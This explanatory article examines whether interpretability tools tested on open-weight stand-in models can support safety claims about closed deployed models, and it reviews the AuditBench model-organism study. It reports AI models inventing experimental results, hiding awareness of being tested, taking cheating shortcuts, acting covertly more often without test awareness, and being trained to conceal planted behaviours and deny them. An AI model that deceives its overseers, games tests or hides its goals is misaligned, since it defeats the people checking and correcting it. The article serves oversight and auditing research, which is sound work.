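# Validating interpretability methods on open-weight stand-in models instead of the deployed model

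## Why do reviewers test a developer's method on other models?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and developers have begun to use it as evidence that their models are safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one language model, released with two levels of safeguards) describes running a tool that turns the model's internal state into English sentences. The sentences suggested that the model sometimes took a conversation for a test without saying so, and sometimes knew that it was making up a result. Anthropic judged that none of this pointed to significant misalignment, meaning a serious gap between the model's aims and the ones its makers intended. An outside reviewer can send prompts to Fable 5.1, but can't access its internal state to rerun the tool.

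Reviewers usually get around this by running the same procedure on an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen or Z.ai's GLM. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, inspect its internals and train it further. An open-weight model used for this purpose is a stand-in model, and the proprietary model that the developer makes its safety claim about is the deployed model. The practice is slightly odd, since the safety claim is about a different model from the one being tested. Whether it makes sense depends on what the reviewer is testing, and people tend to conflate several different things when they say that an interpretability tool "works".

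### What the tools read and change

A language model processes text in short pieces, called tokens, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, one of these lists, the residual stream, passes through every layer. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a prediction of the next token. So if a model has detected halfway through its layers that the user is a doctor, or that the question is a trick, that information is presumably somewhere in the stream. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a person can't understand the raw numbers by looking at them.

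One simple way to get something out of them is to compare averages. Suppose a model's residual stream held three numbers instead of thousands. A researcher gives the model a batch of honest statements and a batch of deceptive ones, records the stream at one chosen layer, and averages each batch. Say the honest average is (3, 1, 1) and the deceptive average is (2, 4, 1). Subtracting gives a direction:

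d = (2, 4, 1) − (3, 1, 1) = (−1, 3, 0)

The researcher can use d to read the model by multiplying the activation for a new statement by d, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The honest average scores 0 and the deceptive average scores 10, so 5 is a natural cut-off. A new statement with the activation (1, 3, 2) scores 8 and is classified as deceptive. Together, d and the cut-off form a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. The researcher can also use d as a steering vector to change the model, adding some multiple of it to the stream while the model is running and checking whether the output becomes more deceptive.

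The direction d is easier to compute than to interpret. It contains everything that differed between the two batches, so if the deceptive statements were longer, d is partly a direction for length. A probe can also succeed by detecting information in the activations that the model doesn't use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how early probing studies extracted properties such as sentence length and syntactic category from a model's layers. They warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from finding information there.

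Steering tests more directly whether a model uses a representation, because it changes the model's activations. But pushing activations in any direction may upset the model's behaviour, so testers also try a control vector, a steering vector made from a contrast unrelated to the question. Even then the result can be hard to interpret. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of steering that model away from its internal representation of being in a test. Some misaligned behaviour rose modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model). Anthropic mentions two possible explanations. The model might behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test might just be part of how it spots attempts at misuse, in which case the suspicion would protect it in real use too.

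Reviewers also can't infer a vector's effect from its name alone. Anthropic made emotion vectors for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, by contrasting activations on stories about characters who felt different emotions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that model's system card, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering towards negative ones reduced them.

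Researchers need a question in mind before they use a probe or steering vector, but not before they train a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Google DeepMind (2024) likened it to a microscope. The dictionary's entries, called features, come without names, so people label them by looking at the text on which they become active. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for the Gemma 3 models. In its demonstration, one feature, labelled as online scams and fraudulent emails, is active on phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam". Strengthening a set of pirate features makes the model talk like a pirate.

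The tool in Anthropic's system card, a natural language autoencoder, uses prose instead of the dictionary. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer that turns an activation into a description and a reconstructor that tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions become more informative during training. This is perhaps surprising, since by their account nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being readable or faithful.

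### Method, instrument and reading

"Average the activations on honest and deceptive statements, then subtract" is a method, a general procedure that anyone can follow on any model whose activations they can record. The vector (−1, 3, 0) is an instrument, which the method produces for one model at one layer. The score of 8 for a new statement is a reading. Similarly, a sound procedure for making thermometers can still produce a badly calibrated one, and a good thermometer can be placed in the wrong room.

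An instrument is usually specific to the model it came from. Another model's residual stream may have a different number of entries, in which case d has the wrong length. If the lengths do match, the two models still learned separately, so there is no reason for a given entry to mean the same thing in both. A natural language autoencoder is tied more closely still to the model whose activations it describes, because both of its halves start as copies of that model. Even on a single model, the same method can produce different instruments. Barez and colleagues, for example, list as a failing of sparse autoencoders that their features are unstable across random seeds, the arbitrary starting points of training.

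Anthropic trained a natural language autoencoder and gave it to an investigator built on Claude, which used it to search transcripts for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. Claude then sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. In one coding session, the model had no means of running code, yet it told the user that the second of its two candidate strategies "wins decisively" in its runs. The autoencoder's readings were short phrases, and those at the tokens of this claim included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

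Anthropic further judged from these readings that the findings did not amount to a significant misalignment concern. The transcripts were also a selected sample, which behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, taken before training was complete. So the developer's own readings come from a slightly different model than the one people use, however well the method works.

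A reviewer with a stand-in model can test the method by building a new instrument on, say, Gemma and checking its readings there. The reviewer still can't check Anthropic's own instrument or its readings. Researchers speak of transfer when a method, an instrument or a finding from one model holds in another. It helps to ask which of these they mean, because a method can transfer even when the finding does not.

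### Why prompting alone is not enough

For many questions about a deployed model, prompting that model is the right test. For example, a reviewer who worries that it will help with a dangerous request can make that request. The difficulty with prompting is evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises, in its output or only internally, that it is being tested.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 into an environment designed to tempt a model into cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. With one extra line at the top of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it was a prompting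 test and it found something. What prompting cannot easily do is the reverse. A reviewer can add a sentence telling the model that it is in a test, but cannot remove a suspicion that the model already has.

Someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot edit its reasoning midway to remove signs of test awareness. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a policy post by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cites an experiment from a joint project with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed the parts of o3's written reasoning that showed awareness of a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

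Models also do not always write down their suspicion. For Mythos Preview, Apollo Research cites Anthropic's figures of 0.8% for evaluation awareness that the model put into words and 6.5% for awareness that showed up only in its activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) highlights a much larger figure from a different measure. Anthropic's internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, for better or worse. Outsiders cannot easily make that estimate themselves, since they cannot suppress the awareness and rerun the audit.

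Apollo Research describes roughly the same limits for evaluators without white-box access, meaning permission to inspect or alter a model's internals. These evaluators cannot tell whether a model that behaved well had recognised the test without saying so, or look for a deceptive goal that safety training has removed from the model's answers but left in its activations. Apollo's post warns that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible.

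Part of this case is somewhat circular. The 6.5% and 43% figures show that prompting misses something only if the methods that produced them are accurate, which is what an outside reviewer would like to check. The o3 and Fable 5.2 experiments avoid this problem because they rest on what the models did, and they seem sufficient to establish that a good result from prompting can mislead. Apollo Research goes further and tells evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always materially affects such results. That is a reasonable precaution, but it goes beyond what these figures show. Apollo also has a stake, as one of the organisations that would receive the access.

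Casper, Kolt and colleagues had already made this argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which contrasts white-box access with black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs. The publicly known voluntary outside audits at the time were mainly black-box, which the paper compares to evaluating software without reading or modifying its source code.

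Developers withhold a model's weights partly because anyone who copies them has the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and weights. Some arrangements let reviewers run tests on a model without being able to copy it. The Forum also accepts that perfect replication may be infeasible where it would expose company-sensitive techniques, and suggests that open-source models may help assessors replicate tests.

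### What an open-weight model makes possible

Reviewers who have the weights on their own machines can record activations at any layer, try a steering vector at ten strengths and compare it with a hundred control vectors without asking permission. They can also retrain the model, which is relevant to Apollo Research's point about hidden goals. That point concerns post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Safety training may suppress a behaviour but leave its internal representation in place. A reviewer can test this on an open-weight model by training the behaviour away and checking whether the probe still detects it.

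Testing on an open-weight model lets other people repeat the work on identical weights. With a closed model, this is hard even for assessors who have been given access by the developer. The Forum notes that replication may require a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation of the original procedure, both of which are often difficult to get.

Developers also care about repeatability, and they do much of their own interpretability research on open models. Google DeepMind builds the closed Gemini models, but its interpretability team works on Gemma and other open models wherever it can, citing good scientific practice and ease of replication. The team trained sparse autoencoders for Gemma Scope 2 on every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and stored about 110 petabytes of data. Few reviewers have the resources to build such a set.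 Google DeepMind hopes outside researchers will use the autoencoders to audit AI agents and to study problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and hallucinations. Anthropic has done much of its interpretability research on its own closed models, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code along with trained autoencoders for popular open models.

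Such releases are sometimes incomplete. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind published the trained autoencoders but not the training data or code, so other researchers could use the autoencoders but not reproduce them exactly.

A stand-in can also provide a known right answer, which even the developer lacks for a deployed model. If a verbalizer describes a deployed model as privately treating a conversation as a graded exercise, nobody has an independent record of the model's state to check the description against. With an open-weight model, testers can deliberately train in a hidden tendency (a planted behaviour) and then see whether the method finds it.

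## What can a result on a stand-in establish, and what does it leave open?

Suppose a reviewer plants a hidden tendency in Gemma, trains a natural language autoencoder on that model, and finds that the verbalizer describes the tendency correctly. Anthropic claimed that autoencoder readings from a different model, Fable 5.1, did not point to significant misalignment. Getting from the reviewer's result to that claim takes several steps, and the Gemma test supports some much better than others.

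### The developer's argument in four premises

A safety argument that relies on an interpretability method has roughly this form:

1. The method works on some models.
2. The method works on the deployed model.
3. The developer applied the method to the deployed model as described, and it gave the reported reading.
4. That reading implies the safety claim.

A method "works" if an instrument built with it usually detects a property when it is present and seldom reports it when it is absent.

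A successful test on a stand-in such as Gemma is direct evidence that the method works on at least one model, and partial evidence that it works on a deployed model such as Fable 5.1. Both models are probably transformers trained on large amounts of text, so a method that works on Gemma is more likely to work on Fable 5.1 than an untested one, though it is hard to say how much more likely.

No result on Gemma can show that Anthropic ran its tool properly on Fable 5.1. Engineers who write safety arguments for other industries treat this as a separate claim, which requires evidence that the testers examined the real object, used trustworthy equipment and followed the procedure. That evidence matters here because Anthropic's activations came from an early snapshot of the model. An outsider would need the developer's records or access to the model to check these points.

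A stand-in test also can't show whether the verbalizer's descriptions support the safety claim. Even perfectly accurate descriptions would cover only the transcripts that Anthropic examined, and someone would still have to judge whether a model that knowingly invents an experimental result counts as significantly misaligned.

The step from test results to real use can be weak even when the developer tests the right model. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The model had done poorly on Google DeepMind's tasks that call for stealth and awareness of its own situation. The reviewers asked separately whether the tasks measured the right abilities, whether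 the model had robustly failed them, and whether the failures carried over to real use. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not robustly show the stealth of a top human on those tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. One reason for caution is that a deployed system also includes memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. The reviewers' diagram of such a system has eleven components, and they say the tests covered only the language model.

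Google DeepMind at least tested Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. A reviewer who starts from a stand-in must first show that the result also holds for the deployed model, and then faces the same problems.

### Substituting one model for another

Safety engineers have a standard format for writing down that extra step, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an organised argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. A safety case covers an individual system and starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless the arguments show otherwise. The developer therefore has to explain why each piece of evidence is relevant and sufficient.

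A common format for safety cases is claims-argument-evidence, a diagram with the main claim at the top, supporting claims underneath, and evidence at the bottom. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived a small set of reusable argument steps from the structure of real cases. In the step called substitution, a claim about one object supports a claim about another because the two are equivalent in the respects that matter. This equivalence is a separate claim, called a side-claim, that needs its own evidence.

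Medical regulation uses the same kind of argument. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can seek clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. However good the existing device's record is, the application must also include evidence of that equivalence.

A reviewer's experiments on Gemma can provide strong evidence that a method detects deception in Gemma. Applying that result to Fable 5.1 also requires the two models to be alike in whatever makes the method work. Experiments on Gemma alone can't show this, because evidence that two models are alike has to include information about both.

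Developers also use one model as a stand-in for another. Google DeepMind expected its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold for immediate successors over about four months, but Barrett and colleagues object that it did not tie this limit to any measurable criterion. Anthropic also makes a substitution when it draws conclusions about the finished Fable 5.1 from an early snapshot. This one is easier to defend because the two versions share most of their training history and Anthropic can inspect the internals of both.

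Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident that a method works on the stand-in and 85% confident that the stand-in and the deployed model are alike in the relevant respects. If these judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. If they are not independent, the chance is still at least 0.80, because doubts of 5% and 15% add up to at most 20%. The chance that the method works on the deployed model is therefore at least 0.80, and it may be higher because the method might work there for some unrelated reason. More experiments on the stand-in can remove only the 5% doubt, and reducing the 15% doubt requires learning more about how the two models compare.

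### Why failures and successes count differently

Developers often support a particular interpretation with a general claim about their method, such as "a high score on this metric means that the explanation is true". That claim covers every model, so one counterexample in any model refutes it. For instance, a natural language autoencoder on a small open model might reconstruct activations very well from false descriptions. A reviewer who found this could reject the general claim without knowing anything about the deployed model.

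Google DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. In their review, Barrett and colleagues gave two counterexamples from even more distant settings, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an erroneous code deployment.

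However, a counterexample has to satisfy the terms of the claim. The reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm was $1 billion, and Knight Capital's loss was smaller than that, so the counterargument depends mostly on the CrowdStrike case. The two incidents remove a reason for thinking that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm, but neither shows that it could.

A developer can respond to a counterexample by narrowing the claim. "A high score means that the explanation is true" might become "a high score usually means that the explanation is true", or "it does so in models above a certain size". This is reasonable, but the narrower claim needs its own evidence. A single counterexample can't refute a claim about what usually happens, so the reviewer would have to estimate how often the method fails. The reviewer also needs to have followed the method properly. If the reviewer trained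 the autoencoder on too little data, for example, its mistakes may reveal little about the developer's procedure.

Success is less decisive, because a method that works on five open models may still fail on the deployed one. This is partly because nobody knows what population the five models represent. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes a model as a combination of an architecture, a set of initial parameters and a body of training data, and notes that researchers have no clear principles for choosing a representative sample of these combinations. Reviewers generally test models they can download, which by definition excludes the deployed model. Five successes are still evidence, especially if the models differ a lot, but they don't directly give a success rate for closed models.

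A method's failure on a stand-in also does not refute a claim made only about another model. Animal studies have the same limit. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. The mouse result refutes the claim that aflatoxins cause cancer in all rodents, but it does not show that they are harmless to people. Similarly, if Anthropic claims only that its tool works on Fable 5.1, a failure on Gemma does not refute the claim. The failure might still lower a reviewer's confidence, particularly if Anthropic's main reason for trusting the tool was that it had worked on other models.

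### How doubt about transfer weakens a reassuring reading

A small calculation shows how much it can matter whether results on stand-ins carry over to the deployed model. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the deployed model has some hidden property, such as a tendency to sabotage code. On stand-ins, the developer's method detects the property in 90% of models that have it and gives a false alarm in 5% of models that do not. The developer runs the method on the deployed model and reports no alarm.

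Let t be the chance that the method works as well on the deployed model as it did on the stand-ins. If it doesn't, assume it raises an alarm 5% of the time whether or not the property is present.

In 1,000 cases like this one, with t = 0.8, the property would be absent in 900, and 855 of those would produce no alarm. The property would be present in the other 100. The method would work in 80 of these but still miss the property in 8 of them. It would not work in the remaining 20 and would miss the property in 19. The property would therefore be present in 27 of the 882 cases without an alarm, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance that the property is present from 10% to 3.1%.

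With p for the prior chance, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

m = t(1 − s) + (1 − t)(1 − f)

P(present | no alarm) = p·m / [p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here m is the chance that the instrument misses a property that is present. The table gives the result for four values of t, along with the chance that the property is present if the instrument does raise an alarm.

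| Chance t that the method works on the deployed model | Chance of the property after no alarm | Chance of the property after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 5.8% | 51% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |

When t is 0, the reviewer learns nothing, because the developer would have reported no alarm 95% of the time either way. Barrett and colleagues make the same point by asking whether any given piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

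At t = 0.8, most of the remaining risk comes from the step from the stand-in to the deployed model. The method worked normally in only 8 of the 27 missed cases. Perfect sensitivity on stand-ins would eliminate those 8, but the other 19 would remain, and the chance of the property would still be 2.2%. Raising t to 0.9 while keeping sensitivity at 90% would bring the chance slightly lower, to 2.1%. The reviewer who was 95% sure about the stand-in and 85% sure that the models were alike would start with a t of about 0.8. Removing all doubt about the stand-in would raise t to 0.85, which would lower the chance of the property to only 2.6%.

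Doubt about transfer weakens the evidence from an alarm much less. Even at t = 0.5, an alarm raises the chance that the model has the property from 10% to 51%, because a method that doesn't work on the deployed model rarely raises an alarm. This assumes that such a method's false-alarm rate stays at 5%. If it raised alarms half the time instead, an alarm at t = 0.5 would raise the chance to only 22%.

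A reviewer can also easily set t too high. The formula uses t only for cases in which the property is present, so t should reflect how likely the method is to work on a model that has the property. A model that hides a tendency well from its users might also represent it in a way that the method misses. If so, the method's success on models with cruder hidden tendencies would make t look higher than it is.

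All these inputs are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish numerical estimates for their review. They considered the probabilities highly subjective, their pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about what the tests measured and whether the results transferred.

### The extrapolator's circle

To estimate t, a reviewer needs to know whether the stand-in resembles the deployed model in the respects that matter. But the reviewer is using a stand-in because the deployed model is closed. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about how biologists and social scientists apply findings from one population to another. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book and suggests that researchers who study language models face many of the same problems.

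A toxicologist who wants to know whether aflatoxins cause cancer in people cannot ethically test them on people, so the toxicologist tests them on rats. The result is useful only if rats process the poison as people do. Establishing that seems to require knowing how the poison acts in people, which would make the rat experiment unnecessary.

One approach is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott points out that, oddly, this makes extrapolation easier to justify when researchers know less, because they are aware of fewer differences. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could strengthen the case for relying on stand-ins by publishing less about its own model.

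Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out, stage by stage, how the cause produces its effect in the stand-in, then compares the stand-in with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why comparing a few stages may be enough. Close to the outcome there may be a bottleneck, a stage through which any effect has to pass. If exposure to the poison produces the same change at the bottleneck in both species, any differences at earlier stages have not stopped the effect from reaching it.

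In the aflatoxin research, species were likely to differ in how their bodies processed the poison. The first phase of processing was similar in mice, rats and people, but in the second phase only mice neutralised the poison extremely effectively. Researchers also found that the poison caused the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded, without causing cancer in people, that the rat was the better model.

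A probe for deception could have a similar chain, in which the model deceives someone, its residual stream represents this in some way, and the probe turns the representation into a score. The stand-in and the deployed model seem most likely to differ in how they represent deception, so a comparison would be most useful there. It should probably compare what the components do, since their positions can be misleading. Trott notes that attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) are generally numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so the third head in one model need not correspond to the third head in another.

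According to Khosrowi, comparative process tracing helps show whether a cause matters in the target, but the size of its effect may depend on quantities that differ between the two populations. Such a comparison might justify believing that the probe's score on the deployed model is related to deception, but it would not justify assuming the 90% sensitivity measured on the stand-ins.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, doubt that Steel escapes the circle. They argue that researchers in the aflatoxin case established each similarity by studying human material, which made the rodent studies redundant. This seems too strong. Human blood samples can show how people process a poison, but only the animal experiments followed the whole process through to a tumour.

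Their other objection is harder to answer. Researchers can be wrong about where the bottleneck is, or miss a second route around it. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs died of heart-rhythm problems or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs had activated a mechanism nobody suspected. Researchers understand how language models work less well than doctors understand the heart, so a reviewer should expect similar surprises.

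Some philosophers are less pessimistic. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls Steel's account the best analysis of such inferences so far, and suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without any process tracing. Howick and colleagues also accept that knowledge of mechanisms can help in well-understood cases, often by indicating that a result will not carry over.

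Khosrowi identifies a more specific problem that arises when the cause has never operated in the target. Suppose free insecticide-treated bed nets have reduced malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would do so in another. The answer depends on whether people there would hang the nets over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If nobody in the second region has ever received a net, existing statistics cannot show what people there would do with one.

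A developer is in much the same position when its model has never shown the hidden property. Goldowsky-Dill raises a version of this problem in an online post about a safety case sketched by Roger Grosse. In the sketch, the developer monitors features of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and goes back to a weaker model if they become active more than a handful of times. Goldowsky-Dill asks how anyone would find these features, since they should almost never be active in ordinary use and current automated labelling requires examples of a feature being active. On a stand-in, testers can create the examples by planting the behaviour, but that does not show what the corresponding feature looks like in the deployed model.

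For the bed nets, Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately. Officials could check whether the insecticide kills mosquitoes from the new region without handing out any nets. A developer could likewise test whether its verbalizer correctly describes something harmless that testers have put into the deployed model's prompt. This would check part of the process on the deployed model itself, although a tendency acquired in training might be harder to detect than a fact in the prompt.

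## How is a method tested on models whose hidden behaviour is known?

A stand-in mainly provides ground truth, a known right answer. A reviewer plants a behaviour in an open-weight model, gives the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and sees whether the investigator finds it. Only the developer could run the same test on a copy of the deployed model.

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. They have planted false beliefs about baking, a love of cats and, in work by Hua and colleagues, evaluation awareness. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models to compare auditing tools.

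### Planting a behaviour and hiding it

All 56 models start from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one to play a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary answers, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy.

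The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, along with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. This training included no demonstrations, but the model started to behave as the documents described when its system prompt said it was PRISM-4.

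At this stage many models confessed to the behaviour. In their blog post on the project, Sheshadri and colleagues give confession rates of about 51% for document-trained models and 9% for transcript-trained ones. Confessions would make the audit too easy, so they collected prompts that drew them out, rewrote the answers to remove anything revealing, and trained the models again. They trained half of the models only on the rewritten answers, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the other half they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions, and these models confessed least. The resulting 56 models cover every combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them.

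### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the audited model and set its system prompt. Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens, it has to name ten candidates for the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if another language model judges any of the ten correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 toolkits. One toolkit was chat alone, and the other 12 each added a single tool.

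Five of the added tools are white-box. Two are steering vectors, one built by contrasting honest and dishonest answers and the other by contrasting answers with confessional and bland openings. The third is a sparse autoencoder. The fourth, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The fifth is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It is related to the verbalizer in Anthropic's natural language autoencoder.

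The black-box tools only require prompting the model in unusual ways. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, and in text completion it continues raw text outside any chat. Each of these three tools also has a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once. Petri, an automated auditing program, tests the model on a standard set of scenarios.

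| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

All five white-box tools did worse than the three scaffolded ones. The activation oracle and the steering vector made from confessional openings were the best of the five, while the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. New methods can change this ranking. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a 59% success rate on AuditBench for a small set of added weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. In that comparison, the next-best method reached 53% and the best white-box method reached 44%.

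The averages also hide large differences between the ways of training the models.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of the white-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Transcripts | SFT | About the same (roughly 34%) |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

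The white-box tools helped only on the document-trained models with SFT, which were the easiest to audit. Averaged over all the tools, audits of those models succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for transcript-trained models with KTO. On that hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best of the 12 gained only 2.1 points.

KTO weakened the white-box tools, which is perhaps surprising because it penalised the models for what they wrote and did not target their activations. The tools were not especially useful on models that had learned not to disclose their hidden behaviour, although one might have hoped that reading activations would help most there.

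### The gap between a tool and an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by asking a language model whether the raw output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

This is partly because the agent left good tools unused. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled it. Steering models towards honesty often produced false admissions of misalignment, and the agent spent its time pursuing them.

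Even accurate evidence did not always help the agent. One model with a planted behaviour writes code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Inferring the behaviour from such a clue is much harder than seeing that the clue fits once the behaviour is known.

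The sparse autoencoder did help with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. In one version of that model, chat alone found the behaviour in one of 16 runs, and adding the autoencoder raised this to eight. But scaffolded prefilling found it in 15 runs, so access to the activations wasn't essential even for this model.

Anthropic's readings of Fable 5.1 passed from a verbalizer to a Claude-based investigator and then to human reviewers. Checking the verbalizer's descriptions one by one would test only the first step. If a reviewer tests the whole process instead, a weak result may come from the investigator rather than the verbalizer. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents might depend less on how a tool is packaged.

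AuditBench also can't measure the false-alarm rate, which a safety argument needs, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses.

### Making sure that the behaviour is there

Mistakes in training can make the ground truth unreliable. After their first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that an average of 11.2% of the KTO training examples contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The affected models had learned to finish their own turn and then invent the user's reply. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The percentages above come from the corrected version, while the earlier blog post gives about 37% for chat alone.

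The two accounts also differ on which of Alibaba's Qwen models was used to repeat the collection, with Qwen 3 14B in the paper and Qwen3-32B in the blog post. Both sizes seem to exist, since auditing-agents, the account that hosts the models, lists 32B versions for download and other researchers have since used 14B ones. The discrepancy does not affect the ranking of tools, which rests on one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. For Qwen, the paper reports only how strongly the models show their behaviours and how often they confess, with no audits.

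A reviewer should also check that a borrowed model clearly shows its planted behaviour before using it. If a method finds nothing in a model that barely shows the behaviour, that is weak evidence against the method. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) set a criterion in advance for how clearly a model must show its planted behaviour compared with the original Qwen3-14B. They then tested their own method on seven Qwen versions from AuditBench, all of which met the criterion.

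### Traces of narrow training

A planted behaviour can also be too easy to find. Training on a single topic, called narrow fine-tuning, may change a model in ways that ordinary training does not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 33 models with planted behaviours, based on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

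They gave 10,000 samples of ordinary web text to each planted model and to the original model it came from. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one activation from the other and averaged the result over all the samples:

δ = average of (activation in the planted model − activation in the original model)

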